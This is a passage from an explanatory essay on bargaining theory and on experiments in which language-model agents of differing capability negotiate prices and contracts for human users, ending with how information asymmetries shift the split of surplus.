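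Under the formula, a side gains half a unit for every unit it adds to its own disagreement payoff or can take off the other side's. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to threats to lower the other side's disagreement payoff. In his model, these threats work only if the parties are bound to carry them out.

Capability often improves a party's disagreement payoff, since capability includes control of resources, but not always. An engineer who has spent ten years mastering a machine that only one factory owns is very capable there but has little to fall back on if negotiations with the factory fail.

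Fear of risk also reduces a side's share. If the weaker side's utility is the square root of the money it gets, so that each extra unit matters less to it, the 50/50 split in the first row becomes 67/33 in the stronger side's favor. The weaker side would rather make a small concession than risk losing the deal. Wealth usually makes people less cautious about a given sum, so having more resources also helps a side bargain in this way, but cleverness alone does not.

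Economists also use an asymmetric version of Nash's solution, which gives the two sides' gains different weights:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^α (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1−α).

When two sides divide a sum of money, the first side gets its disagreement payoff plus a fraction α of the surplus, where α is its bargaining weight. If the sum is 100 and neither side gets anything without a deal, a weight of 0.7 for the stronger side produces a 70/30 split. Equal weights produce the same split if the stronger side would get 40 without a deal and the weaker side would get nothing. Someone who sees only the final split can't tell these two situations apart. The weight is also only a name for bargaining power until something explains where it comes from.

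### Patience

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) explains the shares with a model in which two sides take turns proposing a split. The other side either accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses and makes the next proposal. Each side values a given amount less the later it arrives, according to that side's discount factor, δ₁ or δ₂. Neither side can influence the other with a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came.

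Let *x* be the fraction that the first side keeps when it proposes, and *y* the fraction that the second side keeps when it proposes. The second side can refuse and get *y* one round later, which is worth δ₂*y* now, so the first side has to offer exactly that much. This gives 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*, and the same reasoning with the roles reversed gives 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Solving the two equations yields the first proposer's share:

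*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. If the first proposer has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other side 0.8, the first proposer gets 0.2/0.24, or about 83 per cent. Going first accounts for little of this, because the more patient side would still get 79 per cent if the other side proposed first. The sides agree on the first offer because both can work out what they would get by waiting.

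The advantage of going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the outcome of alternating offers then approaches Nash's solution, given the right disagreement point. If the discount factors of 0.95 and 0.8 are daily and the two sides exchange offers by the minute, the patient side gets 81 per cent, which is the asymmetric Nash solution with a weight of 0.81 for that side. In general, the patient side's weight is ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the rates at which the patient and impatient sides discount the future (ρ = −ln δ).

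Patience counts for less if the talks might collapse for outside reasons, because that risk gives both sides the same reason to hurry. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) derive weights that combine impatience with this risk. With a 20 per cent chance each day that the deal falls through and leaves both sides with nothing, the patient side's share in the example drops from 81 to 62 per cent.

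Rubinstein also considered sides that pay a fixed cost for each round of talks. If the side with the lower cost proposes first, it gets everything. If the other side proposes first, it keeps only an amount equal to its opponent's cost of one round. With 100 units to divide and costs of 1 and 2 per round, the side with the lower cost gets 100 if it proposes first and 99 if it proposes second. On this model, a software agent that can haggle for a fraction of a cent would take nearly everything from a person whose time is worth more than that. But the prediction deserves some suspicion, because it reverses when the costs change from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1.

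Resources make waiting easier. A landlord with twenty flats can leave one empty for a month more easily than a tenant can go a month without a home. Better reasoning, however, does not remove a deadline, and some kinds of capability make delay more expensive. A lawyer who earns $500 an hour loses more income by haggling all afternoon than her retired neighbour does.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes an experiment in which the prompt gave the agents figures for each side's patience. These figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design explained. An impatient person who delegates bargaining to an agent can therefore instruct it to act as if he were patient, though he is still the one who suffers if the talks drag on.

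### Alternatives, rules and commitments

In the second row of the table above, the stronger side gets 70 units because it has 40 to fall back on. Whether that is correct depends on when it receives the 40. A company negotiating with a supplier can keep earning from old stock during a deadlock, but a seller with an offer from another buyer gets nothing from that offer until he ends the talks and accepts it.

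Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticised economists for treating offers that a party can take only by leaving the negotiation as disagreement payoffs. If a buyer and seller dividing 100 units are equally patient and exchange offers quickly, the seller expects 50 by staying, so the buyer can ignore a threat to leave for an outside offer of 40. If the outside offer is worth 60, the seller would leave, so the buyer has to match it but doesn't have to give him more.

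| Value of the alternative | Split if its holder receives it during a deadlock | Split if its holder must leave to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70/30 | 50/50 |
| 60 | 80/20 | 60/40 |

An outside option changes the division only if it is worth more than what its holder would get without it. If a capable agent would get 50 anyway, raising its best outside offer from 10 to 45 does not increase its share, but raising it from 45 to 60 increases its share by 10.

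The principle can help the weaker side more than the stronger one. In the example with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.8, the impatient side expects only 17 units when it responds to the first offer. An outside offer of 30 would nearly double that, but the patient side would need an outside offer above about 80 to improve its result.

The principle predicted the experiment's outcomes well compared with the conventional method. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) ran a broader test in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varying patience, outside options, the risk of breakdown and who moved first. The data largely refuted the theory's exact predictions, and people without an outside option demanded more than it predicted. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more between two conditions when the theory predicted a larger difference. This is decent evidence for the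 direction of these effects, but not for their exact size.

The effect of an alternative also depends on the bargaining procedure. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a seller with one item and two possible buyers. For example, the item might be worth 150 to one buyer, 100 to the other and nothing to the seller. If the seller phones the buyers one at a time and they trade offers on each call, the price is about 75, the same as if the second buyer did not exist. If the seller announces a price to both and they respond with competing bids, the price is about 100. A seller who knows how to arrange the second procedure therefore gains about 25 without being a better negotiator.

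Commitment can change the outcome even more. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. Any higher price would therefore cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it, and a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A buyer's agent gets the same result if the employer has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot be reached. The seller can use the tactic too, and if both sides commit to incompatible prices, there is no sale.

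Small changes in who can commit, and when, can reverse an advantage. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both sides visibly commit to a share before each round of Rubinstein's game, at a small cost that rises with the share. In the limit, as the cost approaches zero and the number of rounds grows, the first proposer and the responder each get the share the other would get in Rubinstein's original game. With discount factors of 0.9, the first proposer gets 47 per cent instead of 53.

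Schelling concluded that intelligence, debating skill, money and strength can be handicaps in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator finds it hard to look as stubborn as someone who really is stubborn. Making commitments that others believe takes skill, but an agent can also be committed without that skill if it is too simple to change its mind.

### The argument from capability to share

With these pieces in place, the argument that more capable parties get larger shares has four premises.

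1. The division depends on disagreement payoffs, attitudes to risk, patience, outside options, the rules, the available commitments and how well each side plays.
2. A more capable party tends to have the advantage in these things, or can acquire it.
3. The other side does not improve its own position enough to cancel the advantage.
4. The more capable party uses the advantage to get more for itself.

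The more capable party therefore tends to get the larger share. The first premise is the best supported, by theory and, at least for the direction of the effect, by experiments. The second holds more clearly for resources than for reasoning, and it has exceptions, such as the engineer and the lawyer.

The third premise makes this an argument about the capability gap. If each side would get 40 units without a deal, Nash's solution again divides the 100 units equally, so each gets 50, only 10 more than it would have had anyway. Likewise, two equally patient sides split the units almost evenly, however patient they are.

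The fourth premise concerns what the stronger agent wants. An agent built to propose even splits will leave much of its advantage unused, just as Claude with reasoning went on contributing in Li and Shirado's public goods games. But a company that pays for a better negotiator usually wants it to use that advantage.

Even if all four premises hold, the weaker side may end up better off, as the lathe buyer did at $135, but the surplus has to grow a lot to offset a large loss of share. If the weaker side's share falls from a half to a sixth, as it does when discount factors of 0.95 and 0.8 replace equal ones, the surplus has to triple for that side to get as much as before.

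### When both sides play well

The strongest objection to counting reasoning skill among these factors is that extra intelligence can't improve a side's share once both sides play optimally. Economists long thought that the split depended on a vague "bargaining ability", but Nash broke with that tradition, as Binmore and colleagues recount. Between fully rational parties, the share follows from their preferences, their alternatives and the rules of the bargaining.

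Optimal play may not require much intelligence. In Rubinstein's game with discount factors of 0.9, the responder needs to know only one number. He refuses anything below 47.4 per cent and offers the other side 47.4 per cent when his own turn comes. No opponent, however capable, can get more than 52.6 per cent against someone who follows this rule.

This is a good objection to the idea that shares keep growing with the gap in intelligence, but it assumes that the weaker side has already found the right rule. Suppose the responder considers only the current offer. He accepts anything above zero, and an opponent who realises this keeps almost everything. If he looks one round ahead and assumes that the talks end there, he expects to make the last offer and get everything. A round's delay reduces the value of that to 90 per cent, so he refuses anything less. If he looked two rounds ahead he would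 accept 9 per cent, and if he looked three ahead he would hold out for 82 per cent. As he looks further ahead, the minimum he accepts alternates above and below 47.4 per cent and slowly converges on it.

A responder who insists on 90 per cent is making a mistake, but, as in Schelling's paradox, he can gain from it. If he will never change his mind and his opponent knows it, she does best to give him the 90 per cent at once, because waiting only shrinks the value of the 10 per cent she can keep. While one side still makes mistakes, a gap in reasoning skill affects the outcome, but it does not always favour the better reasoner. It favours her when the weaker reasoner's mistakes make him give in too easily. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that 19.2 per cent of negotiations by its weakest tier of models ended in a contract that lost money for one of the parties, while the flagship models accepted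 no such contracts.

The models behind the objection also leave out much of what skilled negotiators do. Binmore and colleagues expressly exclude the questions of how to bargain better and how the parties discover which deals are possible. Nash assumed that each side knows the other's preferences. The weak agents who sold the lathe lacked this knowledge because neither mentioned the delivery date. Hidden information also favors the better-informed side.

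Rationality does not always determine each side's share. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, changed Rubinstein's model so that the two sides play a game with each other while they disagree, as a firm and its workers might during a dispute. If both sides are patient enough, several outcomes can be consistent with fully rational play, including some with costly delay. Even in Rubinstein's original model, any division is consistent with rational play if the sides can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both have discount factors above 0.99. Something else must then select the outcome, such as custom or one side's skill at making its preferred split seem the natural one. Neither model identifies this factor, so skill could decide the shares, but the models don't show that it does.

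The other reply is that capability can change what the objection takes as given, even when nobody makes mistakes. A party with more resources can wait longer, one that is better at searching can find offers elsewhere that are worth leaving for, and one that controls the marketplace can choose the procedure. Giving a tenant the same negotiating software as his landlord would correct the tenant's errors, but he would still need a home by the first of the month.

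## Experiments in which stronger and weaker AI agents bargain

Researchers can test part of this with language models by replacing the agent on one side of a bargain while keeping the goods, the limit prices and the other agent the same. Several groups have published such tests since 2025, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Some report that a stronger agent takes more from a weaker one. Others find that the company behind a model is a better predictor of who gains than the model's strength, or that better models do not bargain better. Differences in which agents were paired and what they could bargain about explain much of the apparent conflict.

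### Changing the agent on one side

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over the prices of real vehicles, electronic devices and houses. The models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba and ranged from the old GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and itself.

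The seller's agent affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. The discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model sold to GPT-3.5, but by only 2.6 points depending on which model bought from it.

To estimate what a mismatch costs, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared 39 negotiations that all seven pairings in the table completed. The last column gives the change from the price two strong agents agreed on.

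| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Average price | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $1,423,090 | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $1,452,699 | +2.1% |
| Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | $1,454,633 | +2.2% |
| Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | $1,438,834 | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | $1,221,980 | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-7B | 13.1% | $1,314,796 | −7.6% |
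| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-14B | 11.3% | $1,325,570 | −6.9% |

A weak buyer's agent therefore cost its user 1 or 2 per cent, and a weak seller's agent cost its user 7 to 14 per cent. The paper says that the seller "earns" that much less, but these figures are falls in price, and profit falls by a larger percentage. If a shopkeeper usually gets $100 for something that cost her $80, a 14.1 per cent drop in the price reduces her profit by about 70 per cent.

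Model size had a similar effect. The researchers compared six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers, whether they faced other Qwen2.5 versions or DeepSeek-R1.

But better prices did not always bring more profit. o3 negotiated the best prices but closed fewer deals than average as a seller. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, and also closed deals at a good rate. Weak agents also lost money through errors. Qwen-7B exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.8 per cent as a buyer and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9 per cent, compared with 1.7 and 0.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

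Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of a better agent on trades of people's own belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. A Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees again.

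Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

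In the mixed markets, people with Opus closed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic also ran a regression on all 782 sales, comparing prices for the same item across markets, and estimated that Opus sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less. These are large differences for a typical deal, since the median price was $12. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

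Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. These are raw averages over different items, and in the regression, the buyer's agent accounts for only $2.45 of the $5.55 difference. Anthropic notes that the regression is also limited because the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, its haggling accounts for less of the advantage, although its user benefits either way.

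Liang and Xu ran the most complete version of the comparison in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In 9,840 negotiations, agents bargained over the quantity and payment in a supply contract, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. In one part of the experiment, Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini as buyer and seller in all four possible combinations. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

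| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

A stronger agent helps whichever side uses it. Upgrading the buyer's agent raises the buyer's share by 2.7 points against a strong seller and 10.4 points against a weak one. Upgrading the seller's agent lowers the buyer's share by 6.7 points if the buyer is weak and 14.4 points if the buyer is strong. GPT-5.2 got its larger share as a seller partly by holding out. Its negotiations with a GPT-5-mini buyer lasted 0.43 rounds longer than those with the roles reversed. It made $931 per contract in that role, while GPT-5-mini made $680 selling to GPT-5.2.

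The seller's agent mattered more than the buyer's in the supply contracts, as it had in the consumer haggling. The seller's knowledge of the wholesale cost might explain the haggling result, but in the supply contracts the buyer was better informed. In Project Deal, the two roles mattered about equally. It is therefore safer to conclude that a better agent gets better terms in both roles than that sellers gain more from having one.

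### The size of the surplus

Two agents who bargain over price alone can increase the surplus only by closing a deal they would otherwise have missed. To test whether more capable agents create more surplus, experimenters need bargains with several terms, where each side can concede what matters less to it. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted such bargains from business courses in *PieArena*. In one exercise, the agents negotiate a job offer, each knowing only its own preferences, and have up to six rounds to agree.

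The researchers first had 23 pairs of students negotiate the job offer. On average, the pairs realised 87.4 per cent of the largest possible surplus. The researchers then had 13 language models negotiate with copies of themselves. Each model did this with and without a scaffold, a program that made it track what the other side seemed to want and plan its goals and tactics for each round. The table shows how much of the possible surplus six of the models realised.

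| Model on both sides | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the scaffold, several models did significantly worse than the students, but with it none did. The models that had started lowest gained about ten points, while GPT-5 had almost no room to improve. The weak pairs could therefore have earned much of what they missed, and only needed help organising the work.

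Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit the ranking neatly. When copies of it bargained with each other, they left a fifth of the surplus unrealised, yet *PieArena* lists it among the leaders when different models compete for shares of a deal with several terms. A model that is good at claiming surplus is evidently not always as good at creating it.

In Liang and Xu's supply chain, the average surplus rose from the lowest tier of models to the flagships, but the pattern across individual models was closer to a threshold. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, in the lowest tier, still realised 98.7 per cent of the surplus. The tier's average was low because of the two models without built-in reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at 84.6 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B at 89.8. These two also accounted for nearly all the contracts that lost money for one side, which made up 36.2 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations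 and 20.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's, but only 2.9 per cent of Gemini-2.5-Flash's. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* does not attribute the difference to reasoning, because the two were also the oldest models in the test.

Most of the bad contracts look like miscalculations. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The seller gained from the mistake, but each model was negotiating with a copy of itself, so no stronger party was exploiting a weaker one.

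The conference version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen, Henderson and Hammond, reports more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided which shared projects to fund. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. As the scores rose, the agents realised more of the joint surplus, but the stronger agents also took more from the weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of leading models. Choosing a more capable agent therefore does not guarantee a Pareto improvement.

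Whether the weaker side gains from facing a stronger agent depends on how much of the possible surplus was still unrealised. A GPT-5-mini buyer's share of the surplus fell from 41.9 to 35.2 per cent when the seller switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2. The surplus would have had to grow by 19 per cent to make up for this. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini already realised about 96 per cent of the possible surplus on average when each negotiated with a copy of itself, and the mixed pairs realised about 97 per cent, so there was no room for such growth and the buyer lost money when the seller upgraded.

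The job offer leaves more room for improvement, since two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash realised 75.4 per cent of the possible surplus, or 37.7 per cent each if they split it evenly. If a stronger partner found all of the surplus, the weaker side would gain as long as it kept more than 37.7 per cent. On these figures, capability is most likely to help both sides in complicated bargains where ordinary agents would do badly. Where ordinary agents already realise nearly all of the surplus, a stronger one can change little except the split.

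### When capability does not predict the winner

The four factors in Liang and Xu's analysis explained only 15 per cent of the variation in how the surplus was split. Patience accounted for nearly all of the explained variation, and the models' capability tier for only 8 per cent of it. Every negotiation was between copies of the same model, so the tier figure shows only whether more capable pairs divide the surplus differently from less capable ones, not how a capability gap affects shares.

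When two copies of the same model bargained, the split was often far from equal. The buyer received on average 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. With two copies of Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max, the buyer received 91 per cent. Both agents in that pair were equally capable, so the seller's small share must come from how the model plays the role of a seller.

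Liang and Xu then paired the three companies' flagship models with each other, and each model played both roles. This table shows each model's average share against the other two.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% | 44% |

Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus almost evenly with its own copy but did best against the other models. In its first offer, it claimed 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus. A copy that bargains the same way cancels out the effect of this opening, whereas Qwen3-Max, when selling, tended to respond by adding a margin to its costs and conceding from there.

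Liang and Xu conclude that the provider is a more reliable predictor of who gains than capability is, and that a provider's profile can override capability. This is slightly stronger than the design supports, because "flagship" means the best of a company's own models in the test, and the three flagships may not be equally capable. Some of the provider effect may therefore be a capability gap. But a capability gap can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-Max did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer and much worse as a seller, and no single scale of capability can rank it both above and below the same model.

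This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Project Deal. Opus and Haiku come from one company, so differences between providers could not hide the effect of capability. When Liang and Xu paired two models from one company, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, they too found that the stronger model took more in both roles. A person whose agent is a weaker version of the other side's should expect worse terms, but when the agents come from different companies, which one is newer or more expensive is a less reliable guide to who will do better.

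*The Illusion of Rationality* also found both general and role-specific differences in bargaining skill among six models available in late 2025. In its sale game, the seller would accept as little as 40 units and the buyer would pay up to 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually beat its opponents in both roles, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller but a weak buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both. In a second game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 83.35 units on average when it proposed to GPT-4.1 mini. The full GPT-4.1 bargained much better than GPT-4.1 mini, although their scores on general benchmarks are close.

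A general capability score can therefore mislead about two particular models, even if it predicts shares fairly well across thirty, as it did in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. Differences in capability are large over a wide range of scores, but when two models have similar scores, a habit such as opening high or conceding early may decide the outcome.

The ranking method in *PieArena* shows what a single scale assumes. It gives each model *i* one number for its bargaining skill, θᵢ, and predicts that its share against model *j* will be on average

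logistic(θᵢ − θⱼ + γ + φ),

where γ is the effect of speaking first and φ is the advantage that a role in a given exercise gives to whoever plays it. The logistic function turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. With no advantage from order or role, equal skills give each side a half, and a skill gap of 1 gives the better model 73 per cent. Only the gap counts, as in the argument from capability to share. But because each model has one number for both roles, the formula has no place for a model that is strong as a buyer and weak as a seller.

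The effects of a capability gap also depend on the game. According to the conference version of the scaling study, outcomes were more stable across capability gaps when agents bargained over a treaty than when they divided items or funded projects. The thesis version, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, is hard to reconcile with this, since it reports the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and negotiating diplomatic accords. The two versions may measure different things, but together they do not establish that treaties protect a weaker party. In the project-funding game, agents had more trouble coordinating when money was scarce. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also found that results no longer improved steadily with capability when the parties' interests conflicted most.

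Most of these games had two players. In the thesis's preliminary games with more players, stronger agents kept their advantage and sometimes increased it by forming coalitions or steering the group towards an obvious solution. Weaker agents may therefore be no safer in larger groups.

The exact figures will soon be out of date. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out in 2025, and Liang and Xu expect the rankings of providers to need regular updating. They think it more likely that newer models will also have such profiles.

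### Leverage, instructions and thinking time

In theory, a side with a better alternative or more time should get a larger share. A capable bargainer has to notice and use such leverage. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Rationalis?* that some models did neither. In their house sale, the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay as much as $235,000. People settled at a median of $230,000, while four small OpenAI models, each negotiating with a copy of itself, settled at medians between $225,000 and $228,500.

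The researchers then changed who had the stronger alternative and who was under time pressure. GPT-4o-mini's median price stayed at $225,000 in all six versions that also described the house and its neighbourhood. GPT-4.1-nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. The price that o4-mini agreed on moved the wrong way, from $235,000 when the buyer had the advantage to $226,300 when the seller did.

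Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better. Their evidence is thin, because all four models were small and came from one company. They also did not pair stronger models with weaker ones, so their experiment does not conflict with those that found an advantage in having a better agent. It does show that an agent can fail to use the leverage it has on its user's behalf.

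The models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* responded to leverage, but less than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40 per cent of the surplus, compared with a theoretical benchmark of about 13 per cent. When the buyer was much more patient, the buyer got 71 per cent, compared with a benchmark of about 91 per cent. The difference between the two conditions was 31 points, while the theory predicted about 78. The models probably responded partly because their prompts stated each side's patience as a number in a payoff formula. An agent that had to work out from the conversation that the other side was in a hurry would have a harder task.

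In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents often inferred their partner's preferences accurately and early in the conversation but did not reliably use this knowledge to trade one concession for another, which suggests that understanding the other side may not be the main difficulty. Opening offers and a tendency to accommodate the other side influenced the result more. *The Illusion of Rationality* also found that the first offer largely predicted the final price. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that ranking the games by first offer and by final price gives the same order. The most successful model in that study therefore showed this pattern too, and it may do well partly because its opponents give too much weight to its opening offer.

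This helps explain why instructions sometimes matter a great deal and sometimes not at all. In Project Deal, some employees told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these employees had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on sellers' results, and buyers who gave it did not pay less. Telling an agent to be tough does not give it a plan, whereas the scaffold in *PieArena* makes the agent plan each round, and it moved Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 from twelfth place to seventh in bargaining over several terms.

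The largest test of instructions was an international competition, organised by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that then carried out 182,812 negotiations with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that the strategy in the prompt was one of the main influences on the results. Agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and created more value when the bargain allowed for it. A good prompt can therefore make up for part of the gap between models, though someone with the better model can lose its advantage by writing poor prompts.

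The scaling study found that a larger budget of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model writes while working on an answer) did not reliably lead to better bargains. Liang and Xu varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2 and found that more effort led to faster agreements but did not significantly change the total surplus, before losses from delay, or how the sides divided it. A user with a weak agent probably can't match the results of a stronger one just by paying for more reasoning.

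### People and models at the same table

The weaker side can also be human. *PieArena* also had GPT-5 negotiate with business students at the end of their negotiation course. In 89 sessions, the students played the seller of a property and the agent played the buyer, with only the price to settle. In another 55, they bargained over a job offer, just after the students had a lesson on handling several terms at once. *PieArena* reports that the agent matched or exceeded the human baseline. Ordinary customers would presumably do worse than these trained students. But the students were always the sellers in the property exercise, so it can't fully separate the agent's skill from any advantage of being the buyer.

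Groups can also achieve similar totals by bargaining in different ways. Qian and Zhu (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and specially built statistical agents in the same trading game. People and language models achieved similar total surpluses within their own groups. The language models mostly made cautious, generous proposals, which other language models accepted, while people proposed trades that fitted norms of fairness and were refused more often. The statistical agents proposed aggressively and had many offers refused, but still extracted the most surplus. A generous style works well among others who share it, but Qwen3-Max's results as a seller suggest that it can leave a user with a worse deal against an aggressive opponent.

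### Do the losers notice?

Project Deal was the only one of these experiments to ask people how they felt about their own agents' actions. The employees saw the results of all four markets and rated individual deals before they learned which market was real. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. People with Opus were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by about 0.2 points on another seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

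The employees also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

That may well be right, but the survey is too small to establish it. With 28 people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant, so a moderate preference for the Opus results could have gone undetected. If the two ends of the fairness scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user's bad purchases and bad sales would also cancel out in the average. And because each market left a person with a different set of goods, somebody who got a book she loved through Haiku might sensibly prefer that result even though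 Opus would have paid less for the same book.

The participants were also unusual. They were volunteers from the company that makes the models, trading low-priced belongings with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. An overcharge of a couple of dollars may bother people less in that setting than in a negotiation with a landlord or an insurer.

Still, these employees had a better chance of noticing than most customers will, because they could compare four outcomes for the same belongings. Someone who sends an agent to buy a used bike sees only one price. If that price is within her limit, she cannot tell from the deal that another agent would have paid less.

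## Advantages from knowing more than the other side

An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant that the other does not. For example, the seller of a used bike may know a fact about the bike that the buyer doesn't, such as a crack in the frame. He may also know her preferences, such as that she would pay up to $90. And he may know how she forms her beliefs, and so predict that mentioning another interested buyer will make her hurry.

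These advantages can hurt her to different degrees. If he hides the crack, she may pay more than the bike is worth to her and end up worse off than with no deal. If he only knows her limit, he can push her gain down to almost nothing, but he can't leave her worse off than with no deal, since she will refuse any price above $90. If he can influence her beliefs, he can do either, because he can change what she thinks the bike is worth.

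### What a seller gains by knowing the buyer's value

Suppose a seller has a good that costs him nothing, and the buyer's value for it is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. He names a price, and she takes it or leaves it. If he knows only this distribution, she accepts a price *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so he expects to earn

*p*(1 − *p*).

The seller's best price is 1/2, which earns him 1/4 on average. A buyer who values the good at more than 1/2 buys it and keeps the difference between that value and the price. Averaged over all buyers, including those who don't buy, this gain is 1/8. If every possible trade took place, the joint surplus would be 1/2, the average value of the good. The remaining 1/8 is lost because buyers with values below 1/2 go without a good that would have cost nothing to supply.

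Now suppose the seller knows the buyer's exact value and charges just under it. Every trade goes ahead, so nothing is lost, but the seller takes the whole gain of 1/2 and the buyer gets nothing.

The seller might instead learn only roughly what the buyer's value is, for example which half or quarter of the range it lies in. If he knows that it lies between *a* and *b*, his best price is *a* or *b*/2, whichever is higher. The table gives the expected results.

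| What the seller knows about the value | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the distribution | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Which half it is in | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| Which third | 0.361 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| Which quarter | 0.391 | 0.102 | 0.008 |
| The exact value | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

A seller who learns a little about a buyer's value for a good can gain without making the buyer worse off. Suppose the value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a seller with no costs charges 1/2 when he knows nothing more. If he learns which half of the range the value is in, he cuts the price to 1/4 for the lower half and keeps it at 1/2 for the upper half, so he earns more on average and the buyer never pays a higher price. If he learns which third it is in, the buyer's expected gain is the same as when he knew nothing more, and with finer equal divisions it is lower.

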